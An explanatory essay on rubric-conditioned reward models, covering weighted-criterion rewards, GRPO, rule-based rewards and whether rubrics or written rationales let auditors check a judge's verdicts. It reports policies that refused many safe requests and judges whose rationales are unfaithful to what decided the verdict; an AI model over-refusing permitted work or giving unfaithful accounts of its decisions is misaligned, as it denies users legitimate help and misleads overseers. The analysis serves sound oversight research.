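# Rubric or Reasoning: What Makes the Decisions of Rubric-Conditioned Reward Models Legible

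## How a judge turns a written rubric into a reward

A rubric-conditioned reward model is a language model that judges another model's responses against written criteria and turns its verdicts into a training reward. Developers use these models in post-training, when a language model that can already predict text learns to behave as an assistant. They often describe the models as interpretable or auditable because anyone can read the criteria. But the judge may also write out its reasoning about each response, and it is not obvious whether the criteria or the reasoning lets a person check why a response got its reward.

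Post-training relies heavily on reinforcement learning. The policy, the model being trained, produces several responses to a prompt. Each response gets a score, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. The score must be a number because the algorithm cannot use a verbal judgment. For mathematics and code, a simple program can compute the score by comparing the final answer with a known answer or by running tests. Wolfe points out in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL* that many important applications, including creative writing and scientific reasoning, have no such check. People could score those responses by hand, but not fast enough for training, so developers use a reward model instead.

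### What the different reward models output

A scalar reward model returns one number for a response and no text. Developers usually train it on pairs of responses in which a human annotator has marked the better one. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, give the standard training loss:

−log σ(R(x, y⁺) − R(x, y⁻))

Here x is the prompt, y⁺ the response the annotator preferred, y⁻ the other response, R the reward model's score, and σ a function that converts the difference between the two scores into a probability. The loss constrains only differences, so a score of 2.3 means nothing by itself. A reader also can't tell whether a response earned its score by being accurate or merely by being long. According to *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), such models tend to overfit to artifacts including response length,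 formatting quirks and annotator biases.

A generative reward model writes text about a response or a pair of responses, and the training software extracts the reward from that text. People can read the text too, but the model may apply a different standard from one response to the next.

A rubric-conditioned judge takes as input a rubric, which is a written list of criteria, often with weights. A rubric is called a checklist if each criterion has a yes-or-no answer. The judge's basic output is a criterion verdict, its decision on whether one response meets one criterion. Many such judges are generative reward models with a rubric in the prompt, and they may add a rationale, a text that explains the verdict. But a reward can depend on a rubric without any written reasoning. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained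 a small classifier on the internal activations of a 1.7-billion-parameter model. Their judge outputs only the probability that a response meets a criterion. When this judge supplied the reward, a policy's score on science rubrics rose from 0.232 to 0.643, compared with 0.594 when the reward came from an 8-billion-parameter judge that generated its verdicts as text.

### From criteria to one number

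The pipeline starts with the criteria and their weights. A person may write them, or a stronger model, or the judge itself for each query. The judge then gives a verdict on each criterion: 1 if the response meets it and 0 if not, though some systems use a probability or a graded scale. It may write its rationale before the verdict or after it. Aggregation combines the verdicts into one reward, most simply as a weighted sum:

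S(x, y) = Σₖ wₖ · verdictₖ(x, y), where Σₖ wₖ = 1

Criterion k has weight wₖ. The weights sum to 1, so the reward always lies between 0 and 1, and rewards are comparable between a prompt with twenty criteria and one with seven. Gunjal and colleagues get the same effect by dividing by the total weight. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) uses the same sum, with any criterion-level score in place of the yes-or-no verdict.

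The last step is the policy update. Many systems use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of responses to one prompt. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards (*Selective Successor Eligibility Traces for RLVR*, 2026, reproduces the formula). The update makes responses above the mean more likely and those below it less likely. Because the group's mean serves as the baseline, GRPO does not need a critic, a separate network that is typically as large as the policy (*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, 2024).

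### A summary for the board

Suppose a user asks the policy to summarise a report for a company's board in under 150 words, naming the report's three main risks. The rubric has four criteria, and the policy has produced two responses.

| Criterion | Weight | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 150 words | 0.3 | 1 | 1 |
| Names all three main risks | 0.4 | 1 | 0 |
| Makes no claim absent from the report | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
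| Clear to a non-specialist | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| Reward | | 0.8 | 0.6 |

Response A names every risk but includes a claim that isn't in the report. Response B sticks to the report but leaves out a risk. The formula gives A 0.3 + 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.8 and B 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.6. If these two made up the whole group, GRPO would convert the rewards to +1 and −1, as it would with rewards of 0.71 and 0.70.

An auditor can start checking A's reward before training begins, because the criteria and weights are already written down. A board member might object that an invented claim lowers the reward only half as much as a missing risk, which is an objection to how the rubric scores any summary. Once the judge has scored A, the auditor can read the four verdicts, see that A lost 0.2 on the third criterion, and redo the sum by hand in ten seconds. If the judge wrote a rationale, it may identify the sentence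 that the judge took for an invention, and the auditor can look for that sentence's content in the report. Without a rationale, the auditor has to go through the whole summary and guess which sentence the judge meant. The training update then changes the policy's parameters and leaves no text for the auditor to read.

### One criterion at a time, or the whole rubric at once

A judge can assess each criterion in a separate call or all of them in one. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) chose separate calls for *Autorubric*, an open-source framework for rubric-based evaluation. Citing earlier work, they argue that a judge assessing several criteria at once tends to conflate distinct qualities, and that separate calls reduce halo effects, in which a good impression on one quality raises the scores for others. In the board example, a judge might be too lenient on A's invented claim because A reads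 so clearly. The framework also requires a short explanation with every verdict, so an auditor gets four explanations, one for each decision.

Judging each criterion separately takes more computation. Gunjal and colleagues sampled 16 responses per prompt and had an average of 7.5 criteria per question, so a judge would need about 120 calls per prompt to score the criteria one at a time and 16 to score them together.

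Who does the adding up is a separate choice. Under fixed aggregation, a formula like the one above combines the verdicts. The alternative is to ask the judge for its overall impression in light of the rubric. Gunjal and colleagues tried both, under the names explicit and implicit aggregation. Their implicit judge received the criteria all together and returned a rating from 1 to 10, which they rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The prompt asked for the rating alone, with no verdicts and no reasons. If such a judge gave response A an 8, an auditor would have the rubric, the summary and the 8, and no way to tell an 8 that reflects the invented claim from an 8 that reflects a dislike of the prose. (Nothing forces the two choices together. A judge can read the whole rubric in one call and still return four verdicts for a formula to add.)

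Fixed aggregation also discards information. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) observe in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* that different patterns of verdicts can produce the same reward. A board summary that fails only on length scores 0.7, and so does one that meets the length limit but invents a claim and confuses the non-specialist. GRPO treats the two alike. Unlike an overall impression, however, the reward is computed from separate verdicts, which are still available if someone has kept them.

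### From written principles to rubrics as rewards

Shan and Shao credit *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) with pioneering the use of explicit written principles to guide AI feedback. The Anthropic researchers wanted to train a harmless assistant without human labels for harmfulness. They objected to labels partly because training takes tens of thousands of them, and "no one can feasibly understand or summarize the collective impact of so much information". They wrote 16 principles instead. For each pair of responses, their system drew one principle at random and asked a language model which response was better by that principle.

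This produced 182,831 comparisons. Bai and colleagues combined them with human comparisons on helpfulness to train a preference model, a scalar reward model whose scores served as the policy's rewards. Although anyone could read the principles, nobody could tell which of them, if any, was responsible for a particular reward.

In some runs, Bai and colleagues also had the feedback model reason step by step before choosing, which they hoped would make its decisions more transparent. The probabilities it then gave the options were usually near 0 or 1. Training went better when they clamped these probabilities to between 40 and 60 percent, so a choice the model had argued for with near certainty entered the training data as a 60–40 preference.

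OpenAI's Rule-Based Rewards did away with the preference model as a go-between. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, broke a safety policy into yes-or-no propositions, such as whether a response contains a short apology or uses judgmental language. They had noticed that language models classify narrow points like these more accurately than they rate a response against a long policy. A grader model answers only yes or no to each proposition, and the system takes the probability of the answer as a feature φᵢ of the response c to the prompt p. The total reward is

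R_total(p, c) = R_rm(p, c) + Σᵢ wᵢ · φᵢ(p, c)

where R_rm is the score of an ordinary scalar reward model for helpfulness. Mu and colleagues fitted the weights on synthetic responses whose correct ranking they knew. A large weight here need not mean that anyone thought the proposition important; it means that the total needed that much of a push to come out in the right order. An auditor of this system can read the propositions, probabilities and weights, finds no rationale at all, and still faces an opaque number in R_rm.

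Mu and colleagues combined the share of responses free of disallowed content and the share of safe requests that the policy did not refuse into an F1 score, an average that is low if either share is low. Their rule-based policy scored 97.1, against 91.7 for one trained with human safety labels and 95.8 for one trained with no safety data. The human-label policy produced nothing unsafe, but it refused about 15 percent of safe requests. An earlier attempt with human labels refused every safe request in the evaluation because the comparison data contained too few examples of bad refusals. Such a gap is easy to miss when the policy learns the rules only through thousands of labels. The rule-based scheme depends on the grader, whose accuracy on the propositions ranged from 44 percent for the smallest model tested to 94 percent for the largest.

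OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* reports that the company has used the method since the launch of GPT-4, but that it is harder to apply to subjective tasks such as writing a good essay. In Rubrics as Rewards, from the data company Scale AI, Gunjal and colleagues extend the approach to open-ended questions by giving every prompt its own rubric. They had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria per question, using a reference answer. The criteria can be very specific. For a question about a patient with severe acidosis, one criterion requires the response to recommend about 150 mEq of sodium bicarbonate over the first four hours.

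They tested the medical policy on HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark of 5,000 realistic medical scenarios that 262 doctors from 60 countries helped build, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. Physicians wrote weighted criteria for each conversation, and a language model marks each criterion as passed or failed. In the October 2025 version of the paper, the best variant beat a judge that rates responses from 1 to 10 without a rubric by up to 31 percent in relative terms on HealthBench and by 7 percent on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. HealthBench may favour a policy trained on rubrics because it also grades with them, whereas GPQA-Diamond, where the gain was smaller, does not.

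In the paper's first version, a policy trained with a rubric-free judge scored 0.249 on a 1,000-question subset of HealthBench, while the best policy trained with a rubric-based reward scored 0.319. Training with another rubric-free judge, which compared each response with the reference answer, produced a policy that scored 0.316. Since the model that wrote the rubrics had seen those same reference answers, most of the gain seems to come from the information in the answers rather than from setting it out as a list. The 0.319 policy was trained with implicit aggregation. With the same rubrics, the explicit weighted sum led to a score of 0.298, although Gunjal and colleagues acknowledge that it offers more transparency and control.

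Their ablation of rubric design, which removed one ingredient at a time, bears on what an auditor can learn from a rubric. Policies trained with the full rubrics scored 37.2 percent on HealthBench. Keeping only the criteria marked essential lowered the score to 34.9 percent, so the breadth of the list mattered. Dropping the criteria about common pitfalls changed nothing. Removing the labels that rank criteria as essential, important or optional did no harm either, with a score of 38.8 percent. The judge in these runs gave an overall impression, so it may have ignored the labels or arrived at much the same priorities without them. The scores are compatible with both explanations, and the difference matters a good deal to an auditor trying to infer the system's priorities from its rubric.

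## What it means for a reward decision to be legible

An auditor who sees the word "essential" beside a criterion, and can't tell whether the judge took any notice of it, has a readable text and an unanswered question. Ease of reading is therefore a poor definition of legibility. A better one starts from what the auditor wants to find out:

- What standard did the judge apply?
- Did the judge apply it to this response?
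- Why did this response pass or fail?
- What would have changed the verdict?
- If the verdict is wrong, what should someone edit?

Most of these questions are older than rubric-based rewards. For *Questioning the AI*, Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020) interviewed 20 designers of AI products at IBM, using a bank of questions that users might ask about a model. The questions cover how the model works in general, why it made a particular prediction, why it didn't make a different one, and what change to the case would have changed the prediction. In *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017) say that an explanation should answer at least one of three questions: what the main factors in the decision were, whether changing a certain factor would have changed the decision, and why two similar cases got different decisions.

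Comparing similar cases matters a great deal here because GRPO learns only from differences within a group. In the board-summary example, the auditor has to explain why A scored 0.8 and B scored 0.6, and can't do that from A's score alone.

The question about editing is closer to debugging. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) discusses explanations that highlight the words a model relied on. A developer can use the highlights to see whether the model relied on the wrong words or drew the wrong conclusion from the right ones, and the two faults need different repairs. With a rubric, the fault may lie in a criterion, a weight, the formula or the judge. If the board objects that A invents a claim and still beats B, someone should change a weight. If the judge failed A for inventing a claim that is in the report, the judge needs fixing,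 and rewriting the criterion could make things worse.

This list contains two kinds of legibility. The standard is legible if a reader can tell what earns a reward in general, and a decision is legible if a reader can tell why this response received this reward. Doshi-Velez and colleagues point out that one can explain an AI system the way one explains how to bake a cake, by giving the rules without mentioning any particular cake. But when people ask for an explanation of a decision, they generally mean the reasons for that one outcome. A board member who has never seen a summary can still read the four criteria and object to them. Someone who sees only A's 0 for an invented claim, with the offending sentence quoted, understands that decision but doesn't know that there is a word limit.

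*SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a study of grading in law exams, calls grading auditable when people can check the standard, its application to each script and the final decision. Researchers in language processing usually treat an automatic grader as a predictor of the human grade and validate it by how often the two agree. A scalar reward model that agreed with human raters almost perfectly would do well on that test but leave an auditor with nothing to inspect. Examination law treats a grade as the application of a stated standard and requires a justification for it. German examiners must give a candidate the essential reasons for a grade, but not a reason for every point.

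### Adherence, soundness and faithfulness

Suppose the judge is applying the board criterion that a summary makes no claim absent from the report, and A invents the claim that the company has already renegotiated its loans. The judge correctly gives A a 0, but it may still have gone wrong in any of three ways.

**Adherence** means that the verdict depends on what the criterion says and changes when its meaning changes. Suppose the judge gives A a 0 because, as it correctly writes, the report contains nothing about renegotiated loans. If someone rewrites the criterion to allow background from outside the report and the judge still gives A a 0, it was applying its own standard, which happened to match the original rubric. Its stated reason was valid under the original criterion and was the real reason for the verdict, but the verdict did not depend on the criterion. This is a practical concern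 because, in the tests of *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), most verdicts did not reverse when the criterion was reversed.

**Soundness** means that the reasons in a rationale are good reasons for the verdict. Suppose the judge now overlooks the loans and objects to a figure of €4 million for legal costs. The objection is why A got a 0, and the judge would have given a 1 if the criterion had allowed outside claims. But the objection is false, because the figure is on page 12 of the report. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes judges that, like this one, reach correct judgments for incorrect reasons.

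**Faithfulness** means that the reasons in a rationale are the ones that produced the verdict. This time the judge cites the loans, but the prompt also labels A as the work of a small, cheap model, and the judge treats anything with that label as containing inventions. If the sentence about loans were deleted, the judge would still give A a 0 and cite some other sentence. The judge adheres to the criterion, because A would pass if outside claims were allowed, and the reason it gives is sound. But the rationale is unfaithful because the label decided the verdict.

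An auditor can catch the mistake about legal costs by checking page 12. Careful reading won't catch the other two faults, because the judge that ignores the criterion and the judge that relies on the label could write the same rationale word for word. To find those faults, the auditor has to rerun the judge, changing the criterion to test adherence and the response or the label to test faithfulness.

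In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish the plausibility of an explanation, which is how convincing people find it, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process. They write that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when, for example, a court sees a prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning. They also advise against asking people to rate faithfulness. Anyone who could judge it by looking would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation, so such ratings measure plausibility.

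Soundness is a stricter test than plausibility. The objection about legal costs would convince a reader who hadn't checked page 12, but it isn't sound. Unlike faithfulness, though, soundness can be checked without knowing anything about the judge's internals.

An explanation can also help people make better decisions without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and would make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached its answers.

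Formal definitions are hard to get right. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, start from the condition

Pr(r | X, e) = Pr(r | X)

where r is the judge's ranking, X the evidence in the texts and e the explanation. Once we know the evidence, the explanation should tell us nothing further about the ranking. This has an odd consequence. Suppose a judge reasons before deciding and, because its output is partly random, reasons differently on two runs and reaches different rankings. The explanation then does carry extra information about the ranking, so the condition fails, even though the reasoning produced the result. A judge that attached one stock sentence to every decision would satisfy it.

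Tapwal and colleagues consider the condition too hard to verify directly, so they test a substitute they call cue invariance. They keep the texts fixed, change something irrelevant such as a label, and check whether the ranking or the explanation shifts. This would expose a judge that relies on the label, but it can't show that a judge is faithful, because the verdict may depend on something nobody thought to vary.

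According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), researchers assess an explanation's faithfulness through proxies that rest on different assumptions, the conclusions can vary between tasks and models, and how to validate them is still an open problem. Because an explanation approximates the process it describes and so loses information, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) preferred to ask whether it is faithful enough for a given task or kind of input, rather than seek a yes-or-no answer.

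Adherence also has a precedent in this literature. Jacovi and Goldberg discuss networks made of named components and what happens when a component's behaviour doesn't match its name. A reader who trusts the names will misunderstand the network even though its diagram is accurate. A criterion is also a kind of name for a check. The same problem occurs with human raters. In HelpSteer2, a dataset of rated responses, the written definition of "correctness" asks for a fact check. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that over 90 responses the correctness ratings had a correlation of 0.94 with the ratings for overall helpfulness. Some correlation is expected because accurate answers tend to be helpful, but 0.94 leaves little room for a separate check of the facts.

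### The case for the rubric and the case for the reasoning

Liu and colleagues make both cases in their survey of reward models. Explicit criteria, they write, make the reward mechanism easier to audit, and explicit critiques can improve interpretability. Neither case comes with its premises spelled out. For the rubric, the argument would go like this:

1. Auditing a reward decision requires knowing the standard behind it.
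2. The rubric states that standard.
3. The verdict depends on the rubric and the response.
4. **So** the rubric lets a person audit the decision.

Premise 1 is a claim about what auditing is, and it's hard to see how an experiment could test it. Reading the rubric only partly settles Premise 2, because whether two competent readers would take the same standard from the same words is an empirical question. Premise 3 is empirical. It requires adherence, and nothing else, such as a label or the length of the response, can affect the verdict.

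For the reasoning:

1. Auditing a reward decision requires knowing why this response got this verdict.
2. The rationale says why.
3. What it says is true of how the verdict arose.
4. **So** the rationale lets a person audit the decision.

Here premise 1 is again conceptual. A reader can check premise 2 one rationale at a time, and it will sometimes fail. For example, the rationale "the summary does not meet the criterion" repeats the verdict without explaining it. Premise 3, faithfulness, is empirical.

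Both arguments also have a flaw that better data won't fix, which is that something an auditor needs may not be enough. The rubric is enough when the auditor can redo the judge's work, for example by counting to 150. But an auditor who knows the company well may be a bad judge of what is clear to a non-specialist, and having the criterion in writing doesn't help with that.

Rationales need to be faithful for an audit of training, though this seems unnecessary for a single disputed verdict. If A does contain an invented claim about loans, 0 is the right verdict whatever went on inside the judge, and the rationale is useful because it points to the sentence. But training involves many thousands of verdicts, and an auditor who reads fifty rationales wants to conclude something about the rest. If the label produced A's 0, the next summary with that label may get a 0 even if it contains no invented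 claims, and the auditor could not have learned this from the fifty rationales.

Neither argument depends on the judge's reasons being sound. The auditor is trying to find out, among other things, whether they are, and a faithful rationale that contains a bad reason is about the most useful thing an auditor can find. A developer who reads the objection about legal costs can see exactly what the judge misread.

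### Three imagined judges

Suppose a judge applies the board rubric and returns four verdicts without a rationale. One verdict is that a summary fails the 150-word limit. The auditor counts 163 words, sees that the verdict is right, and knows that cutting 20 words would have changed it. If the limit is too strict, someone can edit the number, and if the judge miscounted, a short script can do the counting instead. A rationale would add nothing, because the only relevant fact it could contain is that 163 is more than 150, and the auditor would be right to ignore anything else.

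The same judge, which gives no rationale, is much harder to audit on invented claims than on the word limit. The two criteria are about equally precise, so a rationale that quoted the offending sentence wouldn't clarify the standard, but it would save the auditor a long search. The auditor would still have to judge the sentence because, as Nagl notes about exam grading, a quotation shows the passage but not that the criterion is met.

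Without a rubric, a judge might give summary A an 8 out of 10 and write three good paragraphs about its directness and its grasp of what a board needs. If the paragraphs are faithful, the auditor knows why A got an 8, but not whether the judge will reward directness in the next summary or mark it down as bluntness. The auditor has to infer the standard from many rationales, and nothing requires the judge to keep applying the same one. If the 8 is wrong, there is no criterion to edit, so the only options are to change the general prompt or the judge itself.

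It is particularly hard to tell from a judge's rationales what it never considers, because the reader has to notice that a subject is missing. Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, had three Claude models grade security reports in which the researchers had planted flaws. When the models gave a free-form verdict, with no checklist and no instruction to check for completeness, Sonnet passed every report that had missed a finding, Haiku passed 83.3 percent of them and Opus passed 75 percent.

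The third imagined judge has a rubric with one criterion, "the answer is helpful". Formally it's a rubric-conditioned judge, with a written criterion, a verdict and a weight of 1. Suppose it fails A and explains that a board needs figures and the summary has none. The requirement to include figures is a standard, but it appears only in the rationale, which covers one response, and not in the rubric. The rationale gives the auditor a reason in addition to the word "helpful" and a 0, but the auditor is still in much the same position as with the eloquent judge, which has no rubric.

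Vague criteria have this effect on real judges too. Shan and Shao observe that the meaning of a term like "helpfulness" depends heavily on a user's unstated context. When Asgari and colleagues gave three models specific, hand-written checks, the models passed between 95.8 and 100 percent of the correct reports. With a generic scale from 1 to 5 for groundedness, completeness and actionability, where only a 5 counted as a pass, Haiku passed 12.5 percent of the correct reports, Sonnet 56.2 percent and Opus 79.2 percent. Part of that spread comes from how readily each model awards a top mark, so vagueness doesn't explain all of it. But an auditor who had only the text of the scale could not have told which of these three standards a judge was applying.

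Most criteria are less exact than a word limit but more exact than "helpful". In a human audit of 600 criterion verdicts from GPT-4o, Xie and colleagues found that the disagreements were concentrated in qualities such as completeness, specificity and clarity, rather than in hard constraints. The board rubric has both kinds of criteria. A rationale has nothing to add about the word limit but a good deal to add about "clear to a non-specialist", so the rubric alone can make only part of a reward fully legible.

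### What "interpretable" and "auditable" rest on

Papers often call rubric rewards auditable or interpretable because of their form. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) calls a reward that grades each named criterion "decomposed and auditable rather than a scalar to be trusted". In *CDRRM* (2026), combining criteria across several dimensions yields "a transparent and interpretable evaluation". Shan and Shao define rubrics as breaking an evaluation into interpretable, auditable components. These descriptions fit the rubric, but applying them to the decision assumes that the reward model followed it. Jacovi and Goldberg warn against this step, arguing that "inherently interpretable" is a claim that needs to be verified. Their example is attention, the weights a network places on different parts of its input, which some researchers considered inherently interpretable until others questioned its faithfulness.

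In *ARCANE*, Masters, Grześkiewicz and Albrecht (2026) try to measure legibility. In their system, a manager model asks a stakeholder about their preferences and writes a weighted rubric, which guides other models' work and ranks the results. To judge whether practitioners would find the learned rubrics compact, legible and auditable, they count the criteria and the tokens (word fragments) per criterion, and measure the spread of the weights. The learned rubrics come close to the ones experts wrote, at about 12 criteria of 17 or 18 tokens each. They also compare some learned criteria with the experts' and conclude from inspection that the learned ones are transparent and auditable.

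These three measures assess how tidy a rubric is. A rubric made of twelve short, equally weighted variations on "output is good" would do very well on all of them, although the team's guidelines for rubric writers warn against criteria that vague. A milder form of the problem appears in their examples. For a task about assigning tables to vendors, the expert's criterion is that the plan honours requests about location, electricity and neighbours where feasible, or justifies departing from them. The learned criterion is that preferences are "handled or justified", which is shorter, but "handled" could mean honoured, considered or merely mentioned.

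Masters and colleagues use "faithfulness" to mean agreement with the stakeholder, which they test by checking whether the learned rubric ranks eight outputs in the same order as the reference rubric. The score, where 1 is a perfect match, rose from 0.80 for a rubric written without consulting the stakeholder to 0.87 after training. This is good evidence that the rubric captures what the stakeholder wants, but it doesn't show whether a person can work out why an output got its score.

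Jacovi and Goldberg describe a more direct test, forward simulation, in which people see an input and an explanation, but not the model, and try to predict the model's decision. For a rubric, people would see the criteria and a response and try to predict the verdict. Their predictions would probably be near-perfect for a word limit and poor for "helpful", regardless of how many tokens each criterion takes.

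Claims about rationales have been no better supported. In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) reviewed claims that written reasoning makes language-model judges more transparent and interpretable. Some of the studies making these claims didn't evaluate the explanations at all, others checked whether they were coherent or consistent, and none examined whether they were faithful.

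## How much can be checked from the criteria and verdicts alone

None of the studies in that review had tested whether written reasons are faithful, so it is unclear how much an auditor would lose without them. The best case for the rubric is a judge that gives a verdict on each criterion and writes nothing else.

### Auditing the board summaries without reasons

Suppose a silent judge has scored both board summaries, and the auditor has the rubric, the two texts and the eight verdicts. The auditor can explain the exact gap between the scores of A and B. Both summaries pass on length and clarity, so those criteria don't affect the gap. A finishes 0.2 ahead because it loses 0.2 for inventing a claim, while B loses 0.4 for missing a risk. If the board swaps those two weights, A gets 0.6, B gets 0.8, and GRPO pushes the policy toward B instead of A.

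The auditor can do all of this without running the judge again. If the developer has saved every verdict from a training run, the auditor can apply the new weights to them and count the groups in which a different response ranks first. This count is only a rough forecast, since a policy trained under the new weights would soon write different summaries. The auditor can also follow each criterion over time. If the average reward climbs while the share of summaries free of invented claims falls from 80 percent to 40, training is trading accuracy for coverage, which the auditor couldn't see from the average alone.

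Checking whether a verdict is right takes more work. An auditor who knows the three risks can easily confirm that one is missing from a text of fewer than 150 words. Confirming that a claim is invented is harder. Suppose A makes twelve factual claims and the report is sixty pages long. If the auditor happens to start with the renegotiated loans and finds nothing about them in the report, the 0 is right, and it hardly matters which sentence the judge had in mind. But if the auditor finds support for all twelve claims, either the judge made a mistake or the auditor missed something, and the verdict doesn't show which sentence to recheck.

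A pass on this criterion is even more tedious to confirm, because the auditor has to check all twelve claims. Adding "every claim has support" as a rationale wouldn't shorten the job.

A judge can point to a specific sentence without writing prose. The judge in *VERDI* (2026) lists the claims in a response, marks each one as, for example, verified, fabricated or not found, and combines the marks into a verdict, all in a single call. For summary A, the auditor would see "not found" beside the claim about the loans. A judge that outputs only verdicts could also point to that sentence by judging each sentence separately, but this would take more calls. Finer-grained verdicts can therefore provide part of what people want from a rationale. They still don't show how the judge interpreted the evidence. If the report mentions talks with lenders, the auditor can't tell whether the judge overlooked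 that line or decided that talks don't amount to a renegotiation.

### Decision models against judges that reason

All this is useful only if judges that don't explain their verdicts are accurate. A decision model can only answer a question by returning a probability for each of a fixed set of permitted answers. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch tested two of these models, TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's open-weight Decider.

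Rubric or Reasoning compares both with three inexpensive language-model judges, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which reason before they answer and return an explanation with each verdict. Every judge received the same 5,003 pairs of a response and a criterion, with identical criterion wording. The pairs came from nine panels, which are samples of public datasets that people had already rated. Two panels use yes-or-no criteria, and the other seven mostly use scales. The table shows the percentage of pairs on which each judge gave exactly the human answer.

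| Panel | Jev | Decider | Luna | Gemini | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry answers (yes/no) | 81.0 | 80.3 | 77.8 | 76.1 | 79.2 |
| HealthBench replies (yes/no) | 77.1 | 75.4 | 70.4 | 79.6 | 76.4 |
| Learner essays | 13.4 | 47.1 | 14.1 | 29.8 | 15.0 |
| Single dialogue turns | 56.2 | 50.1 | 57.7 | 60.6 | 59.5 |
| Whole dialogues | 48.6 | 41.1 | 46.7 | 56.9 | 46.9 |
| Assistant replies (HelpSteer2) | 48.6 | 63.1 | 39.2 | 54.6 | 46.8 |
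| Long answers to lay questions | 68.7 | 69.5 | 71.6 | 67.4 | 65.0 |
| Replies in chats about a topic | 62.0 | 60.6 | 62.5 | 65.6 | 58.8 |
| Replies in chats with a persona | 56.4 | 57.8 | 60.6 | 60.6 | 57.8 |

Each decision model was compared with three language-model judges on nine panels, for a total of 27 comparisons. Jev was significantly more accurate in 4, significantly less accurate in 4, and within five points of the judge in 8. The other 11 were inconclusive. Three of Jev's four leads were on the yes-or-no panels, the format most rubric rewards use. The Decider led in 8 comparisons and trailed in 5.

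Some of these panels are poor tests of any judge. On HelpSteer2, a constant guess that ignores the reply scores 60.0 percent, more than Jev or any of the language-model judges. On the long answers, a guess based only on whether ChatGPT or a Reddit user wrote the text scores 68.1 percent. The results also don't show that Jev is just as good as the others, because 11 comparisons were inconclusive. But there's no sign here that judges that explain their decisions are generally more accurate.

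Jev judged all nine panels for $0.063 in 29 seconds. Luna cost 29 times as much, DeepSeek 66 times and Gemini 325 times, and the fastest of the three took more than 14 minutes.

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. Jev differs from Luna in its training and probably in much else, and Rao and Callison-Burch never ran a language-model judge with its reasoning switched off. When they ran the three language-model judges at high reasoning effort, Jev led in three comparisons and trailed in two. If reasoning were these judges' advantage over Jev, more of it should have put them clearly ahead.

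### The same mistakes, with or without an explanation

Jev gives no reasons for its verdicts. An auditor who sought a second opinion from a judge that gives reasons would rarely have caught Jev's most confident mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch took Jev's 12 most confident wrong answers on each of the seven panels with scales, 84 in all, and checked how the three language-model judges had answered. Of the judges' 252 verdicts, 242 (96.0 percent) gave the same wrong answer as Jev.

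Some repetition is expected because harsh judges often agree with each other. Based on how often each judge gave the same wrong answer on other responses with the same criterion and human label, 50.3 percent of the verdicts should have matched. Among the Decider's confident errors, 86.5 percent matched, compared with an expected 47.9 percent. Where Jev was wrong, a judge that explains itself would mostly have given the same verdict with an explanation.

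Jev's confident errors may not all be mistakes, though. On the panels with several human raters, 62 of the 72 fell on items where the raters disagreed among themselves. On the essays, human raters put 36.3 percent of scores in the top two of five levels, while neither Jev nor any of the language-model judges put more than 4.2 percent there. Rao and Callison-Burch suspect that the raters followed conventions that the criterion texts don't contain, although they call this account exploratory. If they're right, the judges may have applied the rubric as written, and an auditor would need to edit the rubric. The judges' rationales would not have mentioned the missing conventions, because the judges had not been given them.

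The Decider is an exception. When asked for a score instead of a choice between levels, it matched the human labels on 51.0 percent of the essay criteria, about as often as one rater matches the others. Nobody has explained this result. The Decider's training data included HelpSteer2's own ratings, which may help explain why it did best on that panel. A judge that learns the raters' habits from training data becomes more accurate, but its rubric becomes a worse guide to what it rewards because the rubric doesn't describe those habits.

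The probabilities help somewhat in deciding which verdicts to check first. On six of the seven panels with scales, Jev's wrong answers tended to be its less confident ones, so an auditor with limited time could start with the least confident verdicts. The tendency was modest, and it disappeared on the essays. However, the mistakes that other judges repeat were most common among Jev's most confident verdicts, which this auditor would check last.

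### Verdicts from a model's internal activations

Decision models show that silent judges can match human labels about as well as some judges that reason. Xie and colleagues went further and used a silent judge to train a policy. A language model reads the question, the response and one criterion, and a classifier called a probe multiplies the model's activations at the last token by learned weights. They trained only these weights, using verdicts from GPT-4o.

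With the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the probe reproduced GPT-4o's verdicts on science questions much better than either the model's written "Yes" or "No" or a comparison of the probabilities it gave those two words. The probe scored 0.835 on macro-F1, which averages performance on passes and fails, while written verdicts scored 0.443 and word probabilities 0.449. So the model's activations contained a good deal of information about the criterion that its written answers did not reflect.

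Training accounts for part of the gap, because the probe was trained on GPT-4o's verdicts and the other two methods weren't. When Xie and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on those verdicts, the score for its written answers rose to 0.708. The probe still scored higher in this fairer comparison.

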